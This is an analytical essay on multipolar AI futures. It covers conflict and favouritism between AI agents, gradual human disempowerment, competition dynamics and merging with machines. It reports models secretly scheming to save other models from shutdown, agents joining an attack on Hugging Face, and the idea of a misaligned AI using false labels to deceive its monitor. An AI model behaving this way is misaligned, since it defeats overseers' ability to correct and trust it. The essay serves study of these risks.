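The outcome varied by model, with 120 runs for each. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one copy forcing the others out or didn't end. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one copy had locked out the rest. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to settle the matter.

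Identical AIs can therefore become enemies if people give them incompatible instructions. This weakens the idea that all AIs are natural allies, but the truces suggest that humans may not be able to rely on such conflicts lasting. The agents turned to a human because their conflict came from human instructions. AIs fighting over their own goals might have no reason to.

Scarcity can also lead AIs to attack each other. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) summarises a 2025 simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which agents competed for scarce resources. Claude models mostly shared them. GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 models did so in half.

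### Do they favour their own kind?

Cassel and colleagues tested whether five recent models would help or comfort another AI in seven settings. In one, an agent could give up some of its computing time so that another agent could finish its work. In another, an agent could console a subordinate AI that a reviewer had insulted. Claude Opus 4.8 helped or comforted the other AI 38% of the time, and the other four models did so between 27% and 32% of the time.

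Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than others, while Grok treated other Groks worse. The average gap was at most 13 percentage points, but labels could have a much larger effect. In a test about sharing resources, Claude Opus 4.8 shared 51% of the time with a GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time with a real Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5.

Cassel and colleagues warn that helpful behaviour doesn't prove concern for the other AI, and most of their tests involved only two agents. The effect of labels also suggests that loyalty between AIs of the same family would be easy to exploit. An outsider could use a false label to join a conspiracy and expose it, or a misaligned AI could use one to deceive an AI monitoring it.

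A similar bias appears in larger groups. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) ran 999 games in which 49 models competed, formed alliances and voted for a winner. Models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company than for one from another company. The bias was strongest among OpenAI's models and weakest among Anthropic's. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied groups of 9 to 25 agents from several model families and found that agents cooperated less well when their instructions gave them an identity.

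If these biases lasted, AIs might divide by manufacturer instead of uniting against humans. Fewer experiments have tested whether AIs would favour other AIs, whoever made them, over people.

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), older models chose between products and between academic papers based on descriptions written by humans or AIs. They picked the items with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. A later analysis of the same data, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), detected no extra preference for a model's own writing. The models may favor a style they all share, but a human seller would still lose business to an AI.

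According to Cassel and colleagues, however, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) found that most models sent less money to AI partners than to human ones in games that tested trust.

The most worrying results are about AIs that help each other against people's wishes. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that all seven models tested by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz sometimes acted to save another model from shutdown, even one that had been uncooperative. The researchers don't know why. The models might have been playing a role, copying patterns in their training data, applying a rule against harm too broadly, or acting on a real motive to preserve other models. The researchers also hadn't tested whether a model would do the same for a human worker facing dismissal, so the result doesn't show that the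 models prefer AIs to people.

An inclination to help their peers also led OpenAI's agents to join the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Those agents all came from one company, and Cassel and colleagues point out that they may have seen the whole group as a single self. The incident is therefore better evidence of what copies would do for each other than of what rivals would do.

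### Humans as bystanders

AIs could also harm people without joining against them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs that none of them could win. Laos suffered this way during the Vietnam War. The United States never declared war on it but dropped more than two million tons of bombs there between 1964 and 1973, largely to cut North Vietnamese supply routes.

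Humans would be especially vulnerable in a war between machines because they need clean water, crops and breathable air, and machines don't. Each side would have good reasons to attack its enemy's power stations, which also keep hospitals and water pumps running. Human armies have some reason to spare enemy civilians, since the enemy could retaliate against their own civilians, but an AI that valued no humans wouldn't have that reason.

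The presence of aligned AIs could even make people targets. A misaligned AI could threaten a city to extract concessions from an AI that cared about the people in it, but the threat wouldn't work on an AI that didn't care. An aligned AI might discourage such threats by building a reputation for refusing to give in, but people could die in the meantime.

AIs competing with each other can also harm bystanders without meaning to. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Each tried to get its own work done, and together they flooded the system. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. If AIs competed for electricity and farmland in the same way, people could lose access to both.

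Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if wars between AIs were likely enough to persist, humans might be safer gambling on a single AI ruler. On the earlier figures, humanity starts with a 49% chance of safety in a multipolar world, if one aligned AI is enough to protect people at first. It has a 10% chance under a single ruler, if an aligned ruler would keep people safe permanently. If the multipolar world had a 1% risk each year of a war that wiped out humanity, its advantage would disappear after about 158 years. With a risk of 0.1% a year, the advantage would last almost 1,600 years.

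## Would competition push humans aside?

Competition between AI powers could ruin people even without a war or a conspiracy, if each power just tries to keep up with its rivals. If employing people, asking their permission and looking after them all slow a power down, the powers that do less of these things will get ahead.

Bostrom made an early version of this argument in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. Much of what people enjoy, such as music, humour and play, takes time and energy that could go into work. He suggests that these habits survived evolution partly because they showed possible partners and allies that a person had a healthy body and mind. Digital minds might find easier ways to prove their abilities, such as letting others inspect their software. Those that still spent time on music would then be outcompeted by those that worked all the time. In a bleaker version,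 minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until the economy is still growing but nobody is conscious.

### Companies that run without people

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which ordinary commercial competition pushes humans aside. Software firms sell an assistant for managers that turns out to be good enough to replace most managers. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies deal with each other faster than with anyone else, and eventually a group of them in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing can supply everything the group needs. Critch calls this group the production web.

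At first people benefit. Staff retire on generous terms, and goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that the companies harm consumers. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business to countries with lax ones. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs, and its facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

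Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate themselves to keep up. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to hold one person back. Similarly, he doubts that aligning or shutting down one company would be enough, and he also wants to reduce the pressure to compete.

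Automation alone doesn't lead to this ending. A company could run without any staff and still serve its shareholders, who need breathable air. The companies in the story have opaque goals that came from training software to be productive, so the story also includes a failure of alignment. But even aligned companies could do some of the damage. If a thousand companies share the same air, each company's owners get all the profit from its pollution and suffer only a small part of the harm. Governments have often solved problems like this with laws, but they may find it harder when they no longer depend on the people who would benefit from those laws.

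### What happens when nobody needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because these systems can't run without people. People also steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but much of that influence also depends on people being needed.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, that income would go to whoever owned the AI, or perhaps to AIs that owned themselves, and production would shift toward what they wanted. Workers might get little warning, since in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while automation spreads and then collapse before automation is complete.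 People who expect a job to disappear may also stop training for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

In the milder result that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on shares or state benefits but control an ever smaller part of the economy. In the more extreme one, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an idea that ruined the community that believed it tended to die out with that community. But AIs could keep such an idea going among themselves. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot slipped into in 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. This is weak evidence of a culture that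 runs without people, since people made Sydney famous.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes an argument close to Ball's, that a government that doesn't need its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to listen to them. It compares this future to countries that rely on oil revenue. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments spend heavily on public jobs and services, but their citizens can't vote the rulers out, so they better illustrate how people can live comfortably without much power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This supports the paper's advice to pass a tax on AI use early, while governments still need their citizens.

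If people lose influence in one area, they could find it harder to keep in another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying against limits on doing so and on shaping public opinion.

People can rely on AI without losing power to it. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people delegate decisions all the time and keep the means to change the rules. Disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. That could give societies time to respond, but it could also hide the problem, because every office would still have a human in it.

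*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A financial crash or a serious accident could interrupt that progress while people could still change course.

### How a small difference in growth adds up

Suppose two blocs start out equal. One grows by 30% a year and the other by 27%, because it spends more on its people. After *t* years, the second bloc's share of the total is

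1 ÷ (1 + (1.30 ÷ 1.27)ᵗ)

This is about 24% after 50 years and 9% after 100.

After 50 years, the slower bloc's economy would be about 155,000 times as large as at the start. It would fall behind only relative to its rival, which matters if the rival can use its larger economy to overrule it.

The calculation also assumes that spending on people grows as fast as the economy. If the population stays about the same, it doesn't have to. Let each economy start at a size of 1, and let the second bloc's extra spending on people be 0.03 a year. If that amount stays fixed, then

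next year's economy = 1.3 × this year's economy − 0.03

Growth in the first year is still 27%, but the spending soon becomes a tiny fraction of the economy, and growth approaches 30%. The bloc's share levels off at about 47%. Even if the spending rises by 10% a year, making people steadily richer, the share levels off at about 46%.

| Years | Spending on people grows with the economy | Spending stays fixed | Spending rises 10% a year |
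|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 44% | 48% | 47% |
| 50 | 24% | 47% | 46% |
| 100 | 9% | 47% | 46% |

An economy that grows this fast can therefore keep people comfortable at little cost, but keeping them in charge may cost much more. If humans have to approve every important decision, the cost rises with the number of decisions, and the delays slow growth every year however rich the bloc becomes. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose to companies without it. Competition may threaten people's control long before it threatens their standard of living.

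### When falling behind matters less

Growth of 30% a year can't continue for a century on Earth. The sunlight that reaches the planet carries roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people use now. If energy use grew as fast as the two economies in the original example, it would match that sunlight after about 36 years. If growth stopped there, the slower bloc would still have about 30% of the total. More efficient machines or resources from space would allow growth to continue longer. A limit could also make the rivalry more dangerous, because each bloc could then grow only if the other shrank.

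A bloc with a small share of the world's resources may be able to hold out if defence takes fewer resources than conquest. With 9% of all resources, it could withstand everything a rival about ten times its size had if stopping an attack took less than a tenth of the resources needed to launch it. But if the gap kept growing for another hundred years, the rival would be over a hundred times larger, and defence would have to take less than a hundredth of the resources needed for an attack. Nuclear weapons have given small states an advantage of about this size, and AI might take it away.

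Trade would let the slower bloc buy or copy its rival's inventions, and its citizens could own shares in the rival's companies. This would help a bloc that was less productive, but not one that fell behind purely because it spent more and saved less.

Redistribution could close the gap. If the faster bloc gave the slower one 1.5% of its economy each year, both would grow by 28.5% and stay equal. A government can tax its own companies this way, but the faster bloc would have little reason to pay a rival unless it feared that the rival would otherwise start a war while it still could.

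### Saving first and spending later

The slower bloc could also postpone its extra spending, copying its rival to grow just as fast and using its wealth for people later. Paul Christiano (2019) generalises this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI can use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources can use an equivalent one and gain about as much. If it holds, people who start with half the world's resources and have aligned AIs to help them should end up with about half the influence.

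Humans are less patient than an AI might be, since they need food and houses now. Christiano thinks this may give misaligned AIs a one-time advantage, but not one that keeps growing. For example, suppose people and misaligned AIs each start with half of all wealth. People spend four-fifths of theirs immediately and save the rest, while the AIs save everything. The people's share of the remaining wealth falls from 50% to about 17%, then stays there if both sides' savings grow at the same rate.

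In the post's comments, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value. He also thought people might fail to copy an AI's strategy because they couldn't understand it. Christiano had a related worry that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

In *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) accepts that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with machines at almost any job, but he doesn't think this determines what happens to human values. Parents who hire a security guard can protect their children without being good fighters themselves. Capable AIs could serve human purposes in a similar way.

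He then asks what could still go wrong if alignment were solved. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less, so they have a reason to make a deal, and better technology may make deals easier to enforce. He is more worried about values that have an advantage in the competition itself. His extreme example is a "locust", an agent that only wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something, even making paperclips, would refuse and might fall behind. The locust wouldn't be interested in a deal to slow down, because it wants to burn resources.

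Carlsmith also lists more ordinary disadvantages. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal, and may need to protect fragile humans. They may also spend resources making sure their successors share their values, while a competitor doesn't care what its successors want.

Competition could gradually favour agents that treat growth as a goal in itself, even if nobody builds them on purpose. But selection requires differences between agents, and programs that copy themselves exactly and check the copies might keep the same values for a very long time. Selection would also be much weaker among three long-lived powers than among thousands of companies that keep failing and being replaced.

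People also disagree about how much would be lost. Carlsmith thinks unrestrained competition could be terrible, but he doesn't assume it would leave nothing of value. Locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and fight each other, and if consciousness comes with such intelligence, their world would at least contain conscious minds. One reader of Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value, and thought serious precautions would be necessary if defence in space turned out difficult.

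### Could cooperation win the competition?

On a more hopeful view, the values that lead a group to care for people also help it compete. Honest partners spend less on checking each other, so they can make deals that suspicious rivals can't. AI could help people find such deals, negotiate them and verify that everyone keeps to them. A coalition that did this well could pay for shared defences against hacking and disease, and outsiders would want to join.

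In the growth example, suppose the bloc that spends more on its people gains four percentage points of growth from better cooperation. It would grow by 31% a year instead of 27%, while its rival grew by 30%. After 100 years it would hold about 68% of the total.

This depends on defence using few enough resources to leave some for people, and on nobody having a decisive strategic advantage. The coalition also has to want humans in it. AIs might cooperate very well with each other and leave people out, in which case honesty would survive the competition but humans might not. Liberal countries have done well over the last century, but this is limited evidence. Carlsmith warns that the period is short and tested few of the possible political systems. Those countries also needed educated, willing workers, and AI might remove that need.

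### Would a single ruler stop it?

Bostrom's remedy in his 2004 essay is a singleton, which could tax agents that care only about growth and subsidise those that live in ways worth preserving. A single country that did this would fall behind its rivals, but a world government would have none. Carlsmith also thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locusts. He finds this frightening, because a ruler able to stop dangerous values from spreading could suppress harmless ones too. The ruler would have to control selection at many levels without preventing people from learning and changing.

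Hanson, in *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, distrusts the wish for such control. He traces this wish to our ancestors in small forager bands, who used shared norms to stop a few members from ganging up on the rest. He says he has heard people justify excessive regulation in these terms all his life, and that futurists now talk about competition the same way. His explanation is a reason to ask for evidence before giving anyone the power to prevent the danger, though it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

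A single ruler would also leave plenty of competition inside its territory. Critch's production web depends on competition between companies, not states, so it could form under a world government that let companies compete freely. Officials would still compete for promotion, and AI systems for computing power. Competition occurs even within a single organism. *The Future of Darwinism* mentions a suggestion that neurons compete to form connections. In cancer, a more harmful case, cells multiply at the expense of the body, causing about one in six human deaths.

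In the abstract of his essay, Millidge says that having many AI powers would let people improve alignment by trial and error, whereas a single all-powerful AI would have to be aligned correctly the first time. He accepts that evolutionary competition between the powers could erode their values.

A world ruler could collect the 1.5% transfer in the growth example as an ordinary tax for centuries, but the payments would last only as long as the ruler wanted to make them.

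## Would competition drive people to merge with machines?

People who can't keep up with AIs might try to merge with them by connecting their brains to computers, altering their biology or uploading their minds. If rivalry in a multipolar world pushed most people to do this, there would no longer be a clear line between humans and AIs.

### Who makes this argument?

Millidge argues most directly that competition would drive people to merge with machines. In *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds* (2023), as in his later essay, he expects many AIs instead of a single dominant one. Huge populations of them would copy themselves, specialise and compete, and humans would be too slow and use too much energy to keep up. He thinks human values could stay dominant under a singleton with the right values. Without one, people would have to merge with AI and also stop large populations of independent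 AIs from evolving. He says humanity needs a monopoly on agency, much as a state needs a monopoly on force.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reached a similar conclusion in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argued that unless a world government could stop every small group with a few computers from building a superintelligence, someone would eventually build one, and people using tools by hand couldn't match it. He therefore wanted much closer links between people and computers, starting with brain-computer interfaces.

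Dean Ball makes nearly the same claim in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay from early 2024. He expects people who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". But he is writing about individuals competing in a market, and a market could exist under a world government too.

Other supporters of merging say less about how many powers there would be. According to Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*, Elon Musk described "If you can't beat em, join em" as the mission statement of Neuralink, his brain implant company. The danger he had in mind was an AI that decides to wipe out humanity, which could happen with one AI or many. In *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, McConaghy argues that market forces are driving AI towards superintelligence and that humans should become superintelligent too. In *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience,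 and Singularity*, Al-Rodhan (2026) foresees a hybrid civilisation of humans and machines but does not link it to the number of powers.

### How the pressure would work

The full argument has four steps, and each depends on something that might turn out to be false:

1. Nobody can forbid enhancement everywhere. This depends on rival powers failing to agree on a ban or to enforce it.
2. People who enhance themselves gain an edge. This depends on a human joined to a machine doing better than the machine alone.
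3. Rivals follow. This depends on the edge being worth its cost, and on there being no cheaper way to match it.
4. People who stay as they are become a minority with little influence. This depends on enhancement spreading beyond a few commanders, scientists and executives.

Rival states have sometimes used biological enhancement to gain an advantage and sometimes refrained. In the Second World War, the German, British and American armed forces gave some of their men stimulants to keep them awake. But many countries ban editing genes that children would inherit, and no government has openly pursued it to gain an advantage. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, China imprisoned him. Rival powers can therefore hold back without a world government, at least when the advantage is small and slow to arrive.

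Ball points out that to enforce a hard limit on AI itself, governments would have to use force anywhere in the world to stop people copying software, or else seize or destroy the data centres. Brain implants should be easier to police because they require surgeons and specialised factories. Headsets that work from outside the skull would be harder to control.

A simple example shows when a power would follow a rival that enhances its people. Suppose two equal powers, A and B, share influence worth 100, and each would have to give up 5 to enhance its people. If only one does so, its share rises from 50 to 60.

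| | B doesn't enhance | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't enhance | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 55 |
| A enhances | A gets 55, B gets 40 | A gets 45, B gets 45 |

Each power does better by enhancing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had enhanced. A penalty of more than 5 for enhancing would prevent this, but someone would have to detect cheating and collect it.

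If a power enhanced its people while its rival didn't, and its share rose to only 53, it would have 48 left after paying the cost of 5, so neither power would start. If spending that 5 on more AI raised the share to 65, both would buy AI instead. A power would therefore enhance its people only if that was better than both doing nothing and any other use of the money.

The fourth step could fail even if the others hold. A power might need only a few thousand enhanced people, just as an air force doesn't need every citizen to be a pilot. The result would be a small merged elite above a large unenhanced population, which is closer to concentration of power than to a change in the whole species.

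### Brain-computer interfaces in 2026

Brain implants mostly help people who can't move or speak. Contrary Research's *Building Brain-Computer Interfaces* counted around 50 people worldwide with brain chips in 2023. Neuralink gave its first patient an implant in January 2024 and had about twenty people in its trials two years later.

CBHD's *Brain-Computer Interface Technology’s Impact on Human Personhood, Identity, and Dignity* describes a patient who used a speech implant to converse at 32 words a minute, with 97.5% accuracy on a large vocabulary. That is remarkable for the patient, but ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, so a healthy person would converse more slowly with this implant.

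*The Extended Mind* (2025) describes today's interfaces as read-only. That is true of implants that decode movement or speech, but cochlear implants have sent sound signals to the auditory nerve for decades. Still, nobody can load a skill or a memory into a brain.

Millidge thinks this could change within a few decades. Brains and large AI models seem to represent the world in similar ways, so he expects that fairly simple software could translate between neural activity and the numbers inside a model. People could then exchange thoughts directly, or download knowledge as AI developers now add skills to a model. He thinks the only fundamental obstacle is the limit on how much data an interface can read from and write to the brain.

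The brain might be a tighter limit. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, whether they are typing, talking or playing a video game. Neuralink's first patient already controlled a cursor at about 8 bits a second. If Zheng and Meister are right, a better connection would barely speed up a person's decisions. Millidge could answer that much brain activity never affects our actions and that an interface might read it directly, but nobody has tested this on the scale he imagines.

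Ball expects merging to start with ordinary consumer products. Headbands that measure the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull already monitor fatigue in workers who use heavy machinery, and AI is good at interpreting such crude signals. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also describes work on ultrasound, which could monitor and stimulate the brain less invasively than electrodes. Such devices might spread quickly because they need little or no surgery, but they would also be the easiest to take off.

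### Biological enhancement and uploading

Biological enhancement is slow for a different reason: children take about twenty years to grow up. If AI ability doubled just once a year, it would be about a million times greater by the time a child born today reached adulthood. Parents using IVF can already pay companies to rank embryos by genetic scores, including scores linked to intelligence. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that picking the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better genetic data could raise that figure, and editing many genes at once might one day do much more.

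Biological enhancement could therefore matter if the world slowed or stopped AI development, but in an open race it would arrive too late to help.

Uploading starts from a map of the brain. Scientists have mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. They have also mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which contains 84,000 neurons and 500 million connections, according to *The Extended Mind*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly. A wiring map also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as how each connection changes as the brain learns.

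*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests a cheaper method called "lo-fi" emulation. Researchers would record an animal's behaviour and some of its brain activity, then train an AI to predict both. One group is trying this with mice. If it worked for people, it would blur the human-AI boundary, because the result might act like a particular person without copying that person's brain. Relatives, courts and the program might disagree about whether it was human.

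### Would the human part slow the machine down?

Military planners already face this problem. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) describes how the human role shrinks as weapons get faster. A machine with a human "in the loop" waits for approval, while one with a human "on the loop" acts alone unless the human steps in or it meets a case that it has to refer. Humans may eventually fall "off the loop" because they can't follow what is happening.

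The cost of waiting can be large even if people do only a little of the work. Suppose a job would take humans 100 hours, and an AI works 1,000 times as fast. If humans keep 5% of the job, the total time in hours is

5% × 100 + 95% × 100 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 5.1

The AI alone would take six minutes, so the team takes about 50 times as long. If implants made the humans ten times as fast, the team would still need about 36 minutes, six times as long as the AI alone.

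The difference in communication speed widens the gap. Millidge expects AIs to exchange their internal states at terabytes per second, compared with roughly one word a second for people. A faster link wouldn't necessarily make people think faster, because by his account each step of conscious reasoning takes the brain several hundred milliseconds.

A slow human-AI team could still win if the human made the results much better. Ball suggests this might happen if a close link let the AI use the many things people know but have never written down, such as how to calm an angry customer. But the advantage might not last, because the AI could learn the same things by watching.

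*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments on present-day teams of humans and AI. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Combining the two improved results when the human was better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better. Teams did relatively well at creating things, such as text and images, and badly at making decisions.

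In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave half of a group of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. The cases were tidy summaries written by people, so the trial doesn't show that GPT-4 could have run a clinic. But the doctors' main difficulty seems to have been knowing how to use the AI and when to trust it, and a faster connection to it wouldn't have solved that.

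These experiments used keyboards and screens, and most of the AIs are now badly out of date. Newer AIs are better at many of the tasks, which should make it harder for a human partner to add anything.

After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 1998 he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov under these rules, a month after beating him 4–0 without computers. The computers had nearly cancelled out Kasparov's advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, because they were better at managing their machines.

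For some years the best chess player in the world was probably a human with a computer, but that period ended as the programs improved and the human contributed less. Correspondence players are allowed to consult chess programs for days over a single move, and nearly all of their top-level games now end in draws.

If other kinds of work follow the same pattern, merging would give people a competitive advantage only between the time AI becomes useful and the time it no longer needs human help. Competition would then drive people to merge only if good interfaces arrived during that period. AI is improving much faster than brain implants, so in most fields that period could end before good interfaces arrive.

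Uploading is the exception, because an uploaded mind, like one of Hanson's ems, would run at the speed of its hardware. But it would have to compete with AIs built from scratch, which wouldn't carry abilities that humans evolved for other purposes. Millidge thinks a crowded world of digital minds would more likely consist of AIs than emulations, though he adds that the difference would eventually stop mattering.

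### Merging to stay in control

A power might also keep humans in the system because it doesn't trust its AIs. Enhanced supervisors would then be an advantage even if they added nothing to the AIs' work. In the example above, making people ten times as fast cut the delay from about five hours to half an hour. If several powers all required human approval, the one with the fastest supervisors would have an edge. The pressure to merge might therefore be strongest if the powers agreed to keep humans in charge but still competed in everything else.

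*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* argues that if merging just means faster interaction between humans and AIs, AI can still go wrong in all the known ways, so supervising an AI faster doesn't make it trustworthy. The essay also rejects the comparison people sometimes make between merging and the way the cortex already works with the limbic system, an older part of the brain involved in emotion. A misaligned AI, unlike the limbic system, would be a smarter mind with different goals. Connecting someone's brain to such an AI might only give it a better way to manipulate them.

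### Minds that merge with each other

Merging could also change how many powers there are. In a talk published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge asks why no ancient empire conquered the world. A pharaoh who wanted more land had to send a general, who might decide to become pharaoh himself. Copies of a single AI, like Bostrom's copy clans, would avoid this problem, and Millidge thinks different AIs might also merge into one agent. He compares this to single cells first joining to form animals, and he wants brain interfaces so that people can take part.

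People may also start linking their brains to each other. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes rapid progress in brain-to-brain interfaces, with possible uses from medicine to the military.

If joining a large merged mind were better than staying outside it, everyone might eventually join. Competition between many powers would then produce a singleton without conquest. Millidge hopes that such a mind would have broadly acceptable values, because nobody would join one whose goals they hated. But this would protect only those the mind wanted as members. If humans had little to contribute, it would have no reason to offer them good terms.

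He also mentions reasons why minds might not all merge into one. Minds might join for a while and then separate, as the cells of some slime moulds do. Parts of a merged mind might copy themselves at the expense of the rest, like cancer cells. Light takes minutes to cross a mind built around the Sun and years to reach the nearest star, so distant parts would have to think independently.

### Merging under a single power

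A single dominant power could ban merging, require it or let people choose. A ban would be easier to enforce if no rival could shelter surgeons or benefit from the enhancements. But the dominant power might want the technology for itself, and could become impossible to challenge if only its own members were enhanced.

Compulsory merging would be more frightening. An implant that can write to the brain gives whoever controls its software power over the person who has it. Even an implant that only reads the brain could reveal disloyal thoughts. Ball raises a milder version of this problem when he asks how courts should treat warrants for data about someone's mental activity. Dictators in a multipolar world could misuse implants too, but their subjects might be able to escape abroad.

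A single power could also spread the change over generations, as Matolcsi suggested in the discussion under his 2026 post. He would first have AIs of limited ability keep the peace and make the world richer, while people raised children as they always have. After one or two generations, parents would start using a moderate amount of genetic engineering. A later generation would probably begin to merge with machines, and it would decide for itself what happened after that. He hopes that some people will always decline the next step, and that those who take it will still love them.

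Another participant objected that the enhanced descendants might never feel ready to build superintelligence. Matolcsi agreed that the objection was serious, but answered that perhaps they shouldn't build it then. His plan needs a conqueror or a treaty coalition that can hold back both AI and hasty enhancement for a century or more.

If the ruler left the choice to individuals, people would still compete for jobs and status, and many might merge with machines to keep up with their neighbours. Ball wants the choice to be personal but worries that the market alone won't let people refuse, so he expects governments will have to protect those who do. The Amish show that this is possible. About 400,000 of them live in North America without most modern technology, in countries that use it to defend them. Several rival powers could each protect such a minority, as long as doing so took few resources.

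Merging could also affect the number of powers. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* expresses the hope that many kinds of enhanced mind could check one another and counterbalance a single superintelligence. So if people merged with machines in a world with many powers, the merging might be one reason those powers had survived.

The number of competing powers therefore mainly affects whether anyone could prevent or delay merging, while the technology determines whether merging would give a competitive advantage. If people merged with machines did better than machines alone, many competing powers would find it very hard to hold back. If they did worse, competition would lead each power to build more AIs instead of merging its people with machines. Evidence from chess and human-AI teams suggests that people with brain implants would do worse than machines alone. Uploading could change that, but there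 is little reason to expect it soon, given the gap between a fly's brain and a human's.

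## Would humans and AIs form mixed camps?

Humans and AIs can be allies despite having different bodies and minds. Some people who expect many AI powers think future wars would be fought between mixed camps, with humans and AIs on each side. If they are right, a war of all humans against all AIs would be very unlikely, even if wars in general were not.

### Why mixed camps might form

The simplest reason to expect mixed camps is that AIs may have different goals. AIs that companies and governments build for different purposes would probably come into conflict, as people do. For all humans to fight all AIs, each side would first have to set aside its internal conflicts. Americans, Chinese and Russians, for example, would all have to refuse AI allies that could help them against each other.

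Shared property and law could bind humans and AIs together. An AI that owned shares and settled its disputes in human courts would want those courts to keep working, much like the ems in Hanson's scenario. But a legal system can reliably protect some people and not others. In the 1830s, the United States protected its settlers' property while forcing the Cherokee off their land.

AIs may also depend on local partners. An AI runs in a data centre that uses the host country's electricity and needs its armed forces for protection. The people there may rely on the AI for their own defence. Each would suffer if the other lost a war, whatever they thought of each other. This tie would weaken once robots could build, power and guard data centres without human help.

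Very different peoples have often fought side by side. When Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies. Many came from Tlaxcala, which had long been at war with the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans cared more about their old enemy than about the difference between Europeans and indigenous Americans. They kept their own local government and some privileges for generations. But Spain eventually ruled them along with the rest of central Mexico, so being in the winning camp doesn't protect the weaker members from the stronger ones.

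### Why humans and AIs might fail to make a deal

If humans and AIs did become opponents, both would lose by fighting and should prefer a settlement. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, who also co-wrote the lag-attack-defence model, applies Fearon's bargaining model to AIs with roughly human abilities. He finds three reasons a settlement might fail.

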